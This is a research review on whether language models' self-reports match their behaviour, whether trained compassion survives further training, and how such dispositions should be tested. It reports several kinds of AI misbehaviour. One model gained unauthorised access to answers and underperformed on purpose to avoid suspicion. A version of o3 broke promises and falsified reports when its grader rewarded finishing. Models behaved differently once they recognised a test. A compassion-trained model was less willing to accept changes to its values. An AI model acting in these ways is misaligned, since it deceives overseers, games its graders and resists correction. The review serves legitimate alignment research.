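Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 fully trained AI assistants two human psychology questionnaires, one on broad personality traits and one on self-regulation. The models then did tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. In the sycophancy task, a model answered a moral dilemma, saw it again with a user's conflicting opinion, and could then change its answer. Only about 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent ran in the same direction as in studies of people, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

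This doesn't quite show that the self-reports were uninformative, since a trait could predict a model's behaviour in a direction that would be odd for a human. Even in people, broad traits predict single acts only weakly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Perhaps the questionnaires were unsuited to language models.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared models' self-reports with their behaviour, using 300 new questions about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every question 30 times, and the answers formed five stable traits. Then 151 people rated samples of the models' ordinary replies on the same traits. Self-reports and human ratings correlated at only 0.09 on average, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18.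 The human ratings correlated at 0.51 with those of a panel of language models, which suggests that the traits were visible in the replies.

Models' descriptions of themselves matched people's ratings best for verbosity (a correlation of 0.40), though even that figure is very uncertain with only 25 models. For caution, the trait that people rated most reliably, the correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) matched each questionnaire statement to scenarios about the same behaviour, but self-reports still often failed to predict which of 25 models would show a trait more.

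Contreras found that self-reports of responsiveness, roughly the trait of being a good assistant, correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. This is a concern for character training, where language models often do the grading. A developer who checked self-reports against model judges alone would have thought them fairly accurate. The evidence for the difference comes from a single test (p = .04), so it needs to be replicated.

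The size of the gap also depends on how researchers calculate it. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked models how far they agreed with 56 values, such as equality and social power, in 132 scenarios that each combined a country with a topic. The models then chose between two written actions, one that expressed the value and one that rejected it. Agreement between statement and choice, measured with F1, ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. Yet GPT-4o-mini's statements and choices conflicted in only 15 percent of cases. The two measures differ because F1 leaves out one kind of match, which here was apparently the many cases in which a model endorsed a value and also acted on it.

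Letting models decline to answer also changes how well their statements predict their choices. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *How Elicitation Protocols Shape the Stated-Revealed Preference Gap*, found that statements predicted forced choices much better when models could give neutral answers to the value questions, which filtered out weak preferences. When the models could also abstain from the choices, they abstained so often that the correlation fell to about zero or below.

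### When self-reports are useful

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the researchers behind *The Personality Illusion*, argues that self-reports can predict behavior if the questions are narrow. The study asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions in a specific task, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a card game, instead of whether they were cautious in general. Each model answered under 54 settings that varied the instructions and the randomness of its output. The correlations therefore show whether a model behaves more honestly under the settings in which it describes itself as more honest. Contreras instead compared different models, to see whether those that claim a trait most also show it most.

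| Task | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its own confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | −0.59 | −0.66 |

When a model describes itself and then does a task in the same conversation, its behaviour may match the description only because the description is in its context. Separate conversations are a fairer test, and there the correlation between self-reports and behaviour disappeared for sycophancy. Self-reports stayed fairly similar from one conversation to the next, but sycophantic behaviour in one conversation was unrelated to sycophantic behaviour in another (a correlation of −0.02), so there was no stable tendency to predict. With all four tasks combined, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation between self-reports and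 behaviour across conversations.

In the last row, models made more stereotyped choices under settings where they stated a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes. The statement would mislead a developer who took it at face value, but could serve as a warning sign once checked against behaviour. Self-reports are useful because they are easy enough to collect after every round of training, and a correlation of 0.53 is high enough to help decide what to test first. It still leaves 72 percent of the variation in behaviour unexplained, so self-reports can't replace behavioural tests. The developer also has to establish the link separately for each model and behaviour.

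A mismatch between self-report and behaviour may itself be informative. Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, had 24 models rate their own altruism and then choose between a selfish and an altruistic option in 17 scenarios. The self-ratings averaged 77.5 percent of the way up the scale, but the models chose altruistically 65.6 percent of the time. Andric proposes reporting this difference, the "calibration gap", as a standard measure. The gap was 2 points for GPT-4o and 33 for Grok-4-fast.

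The two percentages measure different things. An average rating of 5.65 on a seven-point scale becomes 77.5 percent, but it is not a prediction that the model will choose altruism in 77.5 percent of scenarios. In one scenario, the choice is between waiting for help and swimming out to a drowning stranger, and a caring adviser might well recommend waiting. Andric also suggests asking models to predict their own behaviour, which would make the comparison meaningful. Across models, self-rated altruism and altruistic choices correlated at 0.36, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.66, so the study was too small to show whether models that rate themselves as more altruistic also make more altruistic choices.

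### Does training change words more than deeds?

The ReSource Project found that changes in people's self-reported kindness were uncorrelated with changes in their altruism. The closest evidence for models comes mostly from prompting. When Han and colleagues instructed models to be agreeable, the models described themselves as much more agreeable but gave in to users' opinions about as often as before. This isn't necessarily a failure, because an adviser can be kind without giving in. Kocielnik and colleagues gave models detailed personas, which made their self-reports more consistent across conversations but did not make their behaviour match those self-reports.

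Prompts can change a model's choices when they describe the behaviour that the test measures. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), a model dividing money gave away 49.1 percent on average when told to be generous and 22.1 percent when told to be selfish.

Han and colleagues compared six base models with their post-trained versions and found that post-training made the models describe themselves as more open and agreeable, and made most of their answers less variable. But they gave the behavioural tasks only to the post-trained models, so the comparison can't show whether post-training changed behaviour less than self-descriptions. Testing this directly for character training would require giving models the same questionnaire and the same behavioural task before and after training.

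### What does the model treat as true?

Another way to check a model's statements is to examine its internal activity. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained models to play characters such as Charles Darwin, who held beliefs now known to be false. They asked whether a model that, playing Darwin, asserts that light travels through an invisible ether also starts to treat the claim as true.

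To find out, they used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside a model as it processes a sentence. They trained the probe on 800 true and 800 false statements until it found the pattern that best separated the two. The probe then gives any new statement a score s, which they put on a common scale:

calibrated score = (s − F) / (T − F)

Here F is the average score of false statements and T is the average score of true ones, so a typical false statement scores 0 and a typical true one scores 1. A rise of 0.1 after training means a statement has moved a tenth of the way from false to true.

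They also tested commitment through behaviour. They presented a false claim as the model's own statement, told the model that many experts disagreed, and recorded whether it stood by the claim. In a further test, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B, the larger of the two models in the main experiments.

| Training | Shift of false claims towards "true" | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
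|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Fine-tuning that causes emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model spoke convincingly as the character but dropped most of the false claims when challenged, often while still in character. Open Character Training, which teaches a character through a stronger model's answers and the trained model's self-descriptions, made the model much more committed to the claims. It also made the model more likely to deny modern facts that the character's era would have rejected. Emergent misalignment produced the largest internal shift, especially for statements that denied historical atrocities or praised their perpetrators.

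Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning selects a character the model already contains, and so doesn't change its knowledge of the world. Emergent misalignment instead changes how the model connects ideas such as harm, authority and truth. The amount of training doesn't explain this difference, because a model trained on a character with as many examples as the misaligned model still shifted less. It is less clear why Open Character Training changed the model more deeply than ordinary fine-tuning. The recipe also trains the model to prefer answers in character to its usual ones, and the experiment did not test the parts of the recipe separately.

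The comparison is not perfectly even, because the models playing historical characters still had an instruction describing the character during the tests, and the misaligned models were tested on different false claims. The probe may also detect how plausible a statement sounds, which is different from whether the model treats it as true. Its scores predicted which claims a model would defend, but only weakly (r = 0.21).

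The experiment's larger limit for prosocial training is that it tests beliefs about facts. Compassion doesn't depend on factual beliefs such as whether the ether exists, and a model could represent "cruelty is wrong" as true without being any less cruel. The experiment does show that two models can sound equally in character but differ greatly in how much of the character they act on when challenged.

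### What can kindness cost a model?

The compassion experiments tested whether people would give up money, time or a seat to help someone. A model loses nothing when it splits an imaginary $10 with a stranger. In Andric's scenarios, the model was advising a friend, and the friend would have made any sacrifice. To test whether a model will make a sacrifice to help someone, researchers need a task in which helping requires something the model otherwise tends to avoid.

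| Possible cost | How a test can create it | Why it may not be a cost |
|---|---|---|
| A lower score | The honest answer earns fewer points | The model may have no tendency to pursue points in that setting |
| A failed task | Finishing the task requires a lie or a broken promise | Training may have taught the model that stopping is the right answer |
| A displeased user | The honest answer contradicts the user | Whether a model gives in to users can change from one conversation to the next |
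| A lost reward | The model believes that its grader prefers the other choice | There may be no grader when people use the model |

Models do not always avoid lower scores. Anthropic has documented a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score would have looked suspicious.

Observing a model's choices when nobody else is affected can show what it prefers to avoid. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), twenty models from ten developers chose between tasks and then had to carry out the ones they chose. The models had similar preferences. A test of kindness could require a model to do a task it reliably avoids in order to help someone. The model doesn't have to suffer from the task, but it must have a stable tendency to avoid it that kindness would have to overcome.

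### When the grader and the developer disagree

Losing reward is the best-studied of these drawbacks. If graders reward honesty, a model that values honesty and one that only seeks a good grade will behave the same way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished these motives by changing what models believed about their grader, the automated process that scores answers during reinforcement learning. The study used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

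The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described what each party wanted but never how a model behaved, so the models had no example to imitate.

The two parties had to have opposite wishes because, in preliminary experiments with only one party, models tended to assume that the others wanted the same thing. A model that followed the grader in those experiments might have been trying to serve its users.

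In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
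| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

For the early version, the odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high when the grader rewarded finishing. For the late version, they were about 68 times as high. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

Keeping the promise meant failing the task in both columns, so the failed task alone can't explain the difference. The columns also differed in which party wanted honesty. The late version kept its promise more often in the second column, 91 percent of the time, whereas it would have kept it less often there if it had mainly followed its developers. In some of its written reasoning, it openly weighed what the grader would reward. An evaluator who saw only the second column's results would have called it honest.

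The method also gave sensible results on models whose tendencies were already known. One was a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to cheat on programming tests. In a test of coding style, beliefs about the grader shifted this model's choices by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

These results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. They don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, which had safety training. Fine-tuning on invented documents may also have changed the models in other ways. Both sets of documents made the early version break its promise less often than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. That side effect can't easily explain why the gap between the two copies was so much larger late in training.

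### Do models behave better when they recognise a test?

Højmark and colleagues taught the beliefs through training partly because a model might treat a preference stated in the prompt as a test. Some models did, including one that reasoned it should side with the users because graders would reward it. Psychologists would call this a response to demand characteristics. When a model recognises that it is being tested, this is called evaluation awareness.

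Models are good at spotting tests when asked to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and agent tasks, some from evaluations and some from real use. They measured how reliably each model rated an evaluation as more test-like than a real interaction. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model in each of the three closed model families did best. But asking a model whether it is seeing a test raises the idea of one, so Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted.

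Models mention being tested much less often in their own reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) found that 11 of 15 models did so less than 5 percent of the time in every condition. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 did so in about 9 percent of the transcripts from one alignment evaluation. *SayDo* (2026), which tested models on hazardous tasks ranging from chat to controlling a robot, found that models suspected a test in 19 percent of single-reply episodes and 6 percent of episodes with continuous robot control. Most of the episodes with suspicion came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

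*SayDo* found no sign of suspicion in Claude Fable 5.2, but it had only summaries of that model's reasoning, which can omit such signs. For Claude Opus 4.8, *Value Leakage* (2026) found clear evaluation awareness in 5.1 percent of full reasoning texts and 2.6 percent of summaries. Weaker signs, such as a remark that the prompt was trying to manipulate the model, appeared in 53 percent of full texts and 29 percent of summaries. A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it, so these rates are lower bounds.

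It is harder to say how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39 percent of the others. Some of that difference may arise because the most obvious hazards look most like tests and are also the easiest to refuse. Suspecting a test also doesn't always make the model cautious. In one episode, it reasoned that the correct behaviour in a simulated evaluation might be to refuse, but decided that it was probably expected to pour a liquid as instructed, and poured it.

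Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested give mixed results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted thoughts about being tested into the reasoning of open models and found little effect on behaviour. However, Aranguri and Bloom found that such thoughts made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on one safety test, and Schoen and colleagues found that they reduced covert actions. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic suppressed this awareness inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model became more likely to misbehave in some staged scenarios. The effect seems to depend on the model and the test, so developers can't apply a standard correction to the scores.

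Training can make safety tests less reliable. OpenAI's training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes another experiment, in which models fine-tuned on documents about how evaluations are designed then scored as safer on safety tests without mentioning a test in their reasoning. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

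## Does a trained character survive further training and pressure?

A trained character can survive some further training and deliberate pressure, but it can also weaken considerably. In one experiment, a model trained on compassionate documents initially did better than one trained on compassionate conversations, but further training on 5,000 unrelated examples erased that lead. The document-trained model still did better than a similar model with no compassion training. OpenAI's model trained on beneficial traits resisted harmful instructions and harmful fine-tuning better than the comparison models, though the fine-tuning test doesn't show that the traits caused the greater resistance.

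### What forgetting means for a model

A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. They stay the same until someone trains the model again. A developer who saves a model and runs it a year later with the same instructions will get the same character, so a half-life in months, like the one for the Chinese students' compassion course, doesn't apply to a model. Whether the character lasts depends on the amount and kind of further training.

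A character instilled in a model during midtraining almost always has to survive further training. Before anyone uses the model, it is trained to answer users and usually goes through a long stretch of reinforcement learning. Customers may then fine-tune it for their own purposes.

A model can also act out of character while its weights stay the same, for example when a user instructs it to behave badly or when a long conversation gradually draws it away from its usual manner. These changes end with the conversation, whereas a change to the weights affects every later conversation.

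### Compassion from policy memos

Brazilek and Tidmarsh's *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) is the most direct test of whether trained compassion lasts. They chose compassion for animals partly because developers rarely train for it, which makes the effect of new training easier to see.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, wrote about 2,500 documents, such as policy memos, research abstracts and news articles. They described institutions that routinely considered animal welfare and got better results, such as more innovation or efficiency, without telling readers to care about animals. Gemini's instructions called for realistic statistics, and one memo reports that a park in Singapore reduced the displacement of urban foxes by 65 percent. The instructions also included the claim that AI assistants come to feel empathy for other species as a natural result of their training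 in helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, on these documents and another on a similar number of short conversations in which an assistant answered questions about animals compassionately. They then tested both copies on ANIMA, which has 26 questions. In one, a farmer asks how to schedule the spraying of 1,200 acres of corn and doesn't mention animals. A good answer brings up the possible harm to animals and suggests practical ways to reduce it. A judge model marks each answer as passing or failing on whichever of 13 criteria apply.

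The model trained on documents scored 76.8 percent and the one trained on conversations scored 40.4 percent. But the first model was trained on about 27 times as much relevant text, about 5.12 million tokens compared with 0.19 million. The document training counted every word, while the conversation training counted only the assistant's answers, which averaged 74 tokens. The result therefore can't show that documents are a better format. Brazilek and Tidmarsh accept this and describe it as a comparison of two whole training methods.

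They did rule out leading questions as an explanation. Many training questions were leading, such as one asking whether yaks on organic farms are more likely to suffer "brutal and inhumane treatment". When they reworded the questions neutrally and kept the answers, the document model still did better, by 7 points.

Another problem is that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and graded the answers, so it may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own writing. In a separate experiment with 1,000 documents per model, training on Gemini's documents led to a score of 46.7 percent, compared with 37.3 percent for Grok-4-Fast's and 38.4 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5's. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that Gemini is better at this kind of writing, but a judge that scored its own style more highly would produce the same pattern. They have not yet checked Gemini's grades against those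 of human experts.

The test also provides little evidence about whether a model would help when helping requires a sacrifice. The documents taught that compassion is good for business, and one of the criteria asks only for alternatives that reduce harm at little additional cost. A model could do well by learning that lesson and still ignore animal welfare when it isn't profitable.

### What 5,000 unrelated examples changed

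Brazilek and Tidmarsh imitated the rest of a developer's training by fine-tuning both models on ordinary instructions and answers unrelated to animals.

| Unrelated examples | Model trained on documents | Model trained on conversations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 points |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 points |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 points |

The last difference is not statistically significant, so the documents no longer had a detectable advantage. Both models in this comparison had been trained on compassion for animals, so we can't tell from their similar results in the table whether they were still more compassionate than they would have been without that training.

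The gap closed because the document model lost about 25 points and the conversation model gained about 11 from examples that weren't about animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the structure of the later examples explains the gain. Perhaps the model learned to give fuller answers, which would meet more of the judge's criteria. Part of the score therefore seems to reflect a model's general answering style, and some of the document model's loss may also come from a change in style.

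### A fairer comparison

A better control is a model trained the same way but without the compassion. Brazilek and Tidmarsh made one by using the process that generated the animal documents to generate documents about urban density, a topic they chose because it has similar political associations. They trained each model on about 2,700 documents on its topic, then on 5,000 unrelated examples. Afterward, the animal model scored 55.7 percent and the urban model 44.8 percent (p ≈ .001).

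This comparison changes the main conclusion because it shows that some of the trained compassion lasted. The two models were trained on the same kind and amount of text, so the 27-fold difference in tokens no longer matters, and the 11-point gap remained after as much unrelated training as had erased the documents' lead over conversations. The conversation model's compassion training may have lasted too, since its score of 51.7 percent is well above the urban model's, but those figures come from separate experiments.

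The two experiments give a rough idea of how much scores vary between training runs, because models trained on animal documents in nearly the same way scored 52.2 percent in one and 55.7 percent in the other. An 11-point gap is clearly larger than that 3.5-point difference, and a half-point gap is well within it. But the comparison with the urban model has no scores from before the unrelated training, so it can't show what share of the effect survived. The same judge scored the answers, and it could still have favoured the style that the animal documents taught.

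Although the documents were about animals, the animal model also scored significantly higher than the urban model on compassion towards people, both before further instruction training (p = .007) and after it (p = .009). This is weaker evidence of persistence than the p-values suggest, because the benchmark had only a few questions about human compassion, the question-by-question results came after just 100 steps of further training, and both models often produced gibberish.

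The published versions of the study differ mainly in wording and emphasis. The March preprint, *Document-tuning for robust alignment to animals*, called the test the Animal Harm Benchmark. In their summary, Brazilek and Tidmarsh wrote that values learned from documents were "substantially more durable" than those learned from conversations. This claim was already doubtful, because the March scores, which were the same as in the later version, showed that the document model had lost far more points and ended level with the conversation model. The later abstract says that the advantage disappears. An April page by Brazilek and Tidmarsh leads with the urban control, which was also in the March version, and leaves out the 77 and 40 percent figures.

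According to *An empirical review of the Animal Harm Benchmark* (2026), the developers named the second version of the test ANIMA to distinguish it from the first. But the experiments used the original 26 questions, while the updated test has 115, so scores under the same name may not be comparable.

### Does earlier training last longer?

A character might last longer if a model learned it during pretraining. Brazilek and Tidmarsh cite Ji and colleagues (2025), who found that further fine-tuning quickly erased behaviours learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behaviours learned in pretraining were far more robust. One possible reason is that fine-tuning mostly changes a model's later layers, as Hong and colleagues (2024) found. If those layers mainly control how a model responds in particular situations, a second round of fine-tuning would overwrite the first but leave most of what the model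 learned in pretraining intact.

Tice and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on character with what they call alignment pretraining. They included documents in the pretraining data that described AIs as either aligned (roughly, behaving as intended) or misaligned. These documents made up less than 1 percent of the training text. The resulting models behaved like the AIs in the documents on a range of measures, and the effect lasted through post-training. Placing the documents near the end of training worked somewhat less well than spreading them throughout.

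The effects of training were less durable in the animal study. In a further experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained models on 5,400 documents that either did or didn't link compassion with AI assistants. Models trained on the documents that made the link became more compassionate, but ordinary fine-tuning then greatly reduced their scores. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that Tice and colleagues got a more lasting effect because they started from base models, whereas the animal study used models already trained as assistants. That can't be the whole explanation, because this experiment also started from a base model. The amount of text may matter more, since even a fraction of 1 percent of a full pretraining run can be far more text than a few thousand short documents.

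Ordinary fine-tuning afterward reduced compassion scores, but reinforcement learning for general helpfulness did not. Fine-tuning on someone else's answers may replace the model's manner as well as the content of its answers. Reinforcement learning may leave a compassionate manner intact if that manner doesn't affect the reward.

*Assert, don't describe* reports that fine-tuning on just 100 passages damaged a model even though the passages favoured animal welfare, and suggests that their lack of variety was the cause. Mistral, another open model, changed less when trained on the same passages. The post also cites an experiment by Brazilek and Seawell in which helpfulness training weakened the compassion for animals that a model had learned in midtraining.

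Early training can also have a lasting effect by changing what a model learns later. Anthropic found that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if they had first trained on different descriptions of the intended behaviour. This would give developers less reason to protect a character from later training and more reason to choose later examples that fit it.

Later training may also remove a trait in one setting and leave it in another. Brazilek and Tidmarsh describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat-like conversations, but it still misbehaved in agent tasks. The same could happen with a good trait such as compassion, so a test in chat might not show whether the trait had survived in the model's work with tools.

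### Instructions to behave badly

Ordinary fine-tuning weakens a character unintentionally, but users sometimes try to override it. OpenAI tested this with the model it had rewarded for fifteen beneficial traits. Before each conversation, Jagadeesh and colleagues instructed the model to adopt a persona. One persona was meant to give misleading medical guidance, for example by sounding certain when it shouldn't. Another was meant to give mental-health responses that OpenAI's rules forbid. A third was meant to give careful medical guidance, to check whether the model had simply stopped following instructions.

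The table shows average scores on five health and mental-health evaluations, where higher is better. The comparison model had the same amount of reinforcement learning without the added training on beneficial traits.

| Persona | Standard training | Training on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Misleading medical guidance | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Forbidden mental-health responses | 0.184 | 0.423 |
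| Careful medical guidance | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The misleading persona lowered the standard model's score by nearly two thirds and the trait-trained model's by about a quarter. The mental-health persona hardly affected the trait-trained model. A persona that told the models to be careful raised both scores by about 0.09, so trait training had made the model harder to steer towards harm without making it harder to steer in general.

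These results are good evidence that a character can resist a hostile instruction, but the test was fairly easy. The trait training had included health conversations, so the pressure came in a familiar area. Each attack was also a single instruction at the start, whereas a determined user can try many approaches and build on whatever works.

Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the core experiments outside OpenAI with their own training data. After 100 steps of training, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B did better on subjects left out of the training and on alignment benchmarks, and it resisted harmful personas better. This makes it less likely that the effect depends on something specific to OpenAI's private data. However, the results were much weaker with two other open models. Samyani and Jozdien think that their data may not have been good enough for those models,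 or that newer models have less room to improve.

### Training to behave badly

Fine-tuning is a more powerful attack than an instruction because it changes the weights. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned both the trait-trained model and a version of it from before reinforcement learning to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. The table shows how far each model's score fell.

| Evaluation | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall after training on beneficial traits |
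|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's model spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trait-trained model learned to give bad medical advice almost as thoroughly as the model without reinforcement learning, as measured by HealthBench. But most of the damage stayed within medicine, while the model without reinforcement learning developed emergent misalignment, with bad behaviour spreading to other areas. Trait training seems to have protected the model's overall character better than the specific behaviour that the bad medical training targeted.

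But the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Only the trait-trained model had gone through reinforcement learning, and 95 percent of that training was OpenAI's standard mixture. As Jagadeesh and colleagues point out, any large amount of reinforcement learning might make a model's behaviour harder to change. The experiment needed a third model with only standard reinforcement learning, like the one in the persona test. It also tested only one kind of harmful training, so we don't know how much more the character could withstand.

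A character that resists harmful training could also resist correction. Brazilek and Tidmarsh noticed that their animal-compassion model was more reluctant than the urban model to accept deals that would modify its values, and deferred less to human users. They take this as a sign that the model had become less corrigible, or less open to correction by people. But its score on a standard corrigibility benchmark showed almost no change (0.365 before the training and 0.367 after). Jagadeesh and colleagues warn that harmful personas could become entrenched in the same way as good ones. Persistence is valuable only if the developer got the character right, or if openness to correction is one of the traits that persist.

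### Long conversations

A model can also drift out of character when nobody is attacking it. *The Assistant Axis*, by Lu and colleagues, identified a direction in several models' internal activity that tracks how closely a model is keeping to its usual assistant character. Models were more likely to behave in harmful or uncharacteristic ways when their activity moved away from the assistant end of this direction. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users often caused this drift, as did conversations in which users asked the model to reflect on its own workings.

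This is a serious problem for a compassionate character because vulnerable users need compassion most. Tests with one question and one answer would miss it, and even the persistence test in Open Character Training added only one follow-up message. Lu and colleagues made behaviour more stable by keeping the model's internal activity along that direction within a fixed range. They conclude that post-training ties a model only loosely to its assistant persona. Restricting the activity while the model runs is a safeguard, but it doesn't show that training produced a lasting disposition.

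### Which traits spread in later reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning can make a trait more or less common even if nobody is trying to change it. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that cause this. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader wants and provides it.

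The basic logic resembles natural selection. Suppose that a share p of a model's answers show some trait. In a simple model of selection, each round of training changes that share by an amount proportional to

p × (1 − p) × (R₁ − R₀)

where R₁ is the average reward for answers with the trait and R₀ is the average for answers without it. If kind answers earn more reward, kindness spreads. If they earn less, perhaps because a kind answer takes longer to finish the task, it declines. If the reward is the same either way, this pressure is zero, though kindness could still change along with some other trait that does affect the reward.

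The first two terms show why a model's starting point matters. For the same difference in reward, a trait that appears in half of all answers spreads about 25 times as fast as one that appears in 1 percent, because training can reinforce only what the model already does. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* explores such "rich-get-richer" effects, which give developers a reason to instil good traits before reinforcement learning. But this helps only if the later rewards favour those traits, since under the same formula a common trait declines quickly when rewards go against it.

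Varied training favors strategies that work in every environment over tricks that work in only one. If all 10,000 tasks in a training run come from a single environment, a trick that works only there has 10,000 chances to earn reward. If the tasks come from 100 environments, each local trick has only about 100 chances, while a strategy that works everywhere still has 10,000. In *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model of the same problem, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still come to dominate if training was varied enough.

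Kindness could benefit from variety in the same way, provided that graders reward it in most environments. OpenAI's training on beneficial traits did something similar by rewarding good behaviour in twelve areas. But as with honesty in the o3 experiment, a habit of pleasing graders would spread just as well under such training. A kind model and one that had learned to please graders would behave differently only when later training, or a user, stopped rewarding kindness.

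The o3 result fits the prediction about reward-seeking, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it and did not find the effect. The replication used Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo's training may have been shorter or less varied than o3's, which would be consistent with the theory. To test that explanation, researchers would need to train the same model on more and less varied tasks with the same computing power, then check how far each version follows its grader.

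## How should a trained disposition be tested?

A good test compares several models trained to be compassionate with several otherwise identical models trained on neutral material. It puts both groups in situations increasingly unlike the compassion training, then repeats the comparison after further training. Automated tools can already run and grade many of the conversations, but researchers still have to train the control models. None of the model studies described so far took every step below.

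### Seven steps

Suppose a developer trains an open model on 3,000 chats in which an assistant responds compassionately to people who are ill.

| Step | Fault it guards against |
|---|---|
| Give control models equal training on neutral material | Any extra training can change a model's style and its scores |
| Use graders who don't know which model they are reading and played no part in the training | Graders may favour the trained model, or writing that resembles their own |
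| Fix the hypotheses and test situations in advance | Researchers may settle on the tests that came out well |
| Test at increasing distances from the training | Success in familiar chats may be recitation |
| Include choices that cost the model something | A model may be kind only when kindness is free |
| Check that the measure works equally well in every setting | A weaker measure can look like a weaker disposition |
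| Repeat the tests after further training and in long conversations | The disposition may not last |

The control models should be trained on neutral chats of the same number, length and format, written by the same teacher model. An untouched copy of the original model is not enough. In the animal-compassion study, Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that ordinary instruction training raised a base model's compassion score from 10.2 percent to between 17 and 20 percent, simply because the model became better at answering questions. To separate compassion from knowledge of illness, a second control group could train on the same questions from ill people, with answers that are competent but show no special concern.

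Language models can do the grading, but the model that wrote the training chats should not, and people should check a sample of the grades. For *Bloom*, a tool for automated tests of behaviour, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) compared model judges' scores with their own on 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with them best, with a correlation of 0.86. This may overstate the agreement, because they had refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of Claude models. The 40 transcripts also covered 12 behaviours, so a compassion test would need its own check.

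Graders should see only the conversation, without any hidden instructions. Gentle wording could still reveal which models are the compassionate ones, so graders should be asked about acts, such as whether the model warned someone of a danger. Researchers should also report average scores, not just the share of answers above some threshold. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that its judge gave only about ten different scores, so the share beyond a threshold mostly reflected how often it gave one particular score.

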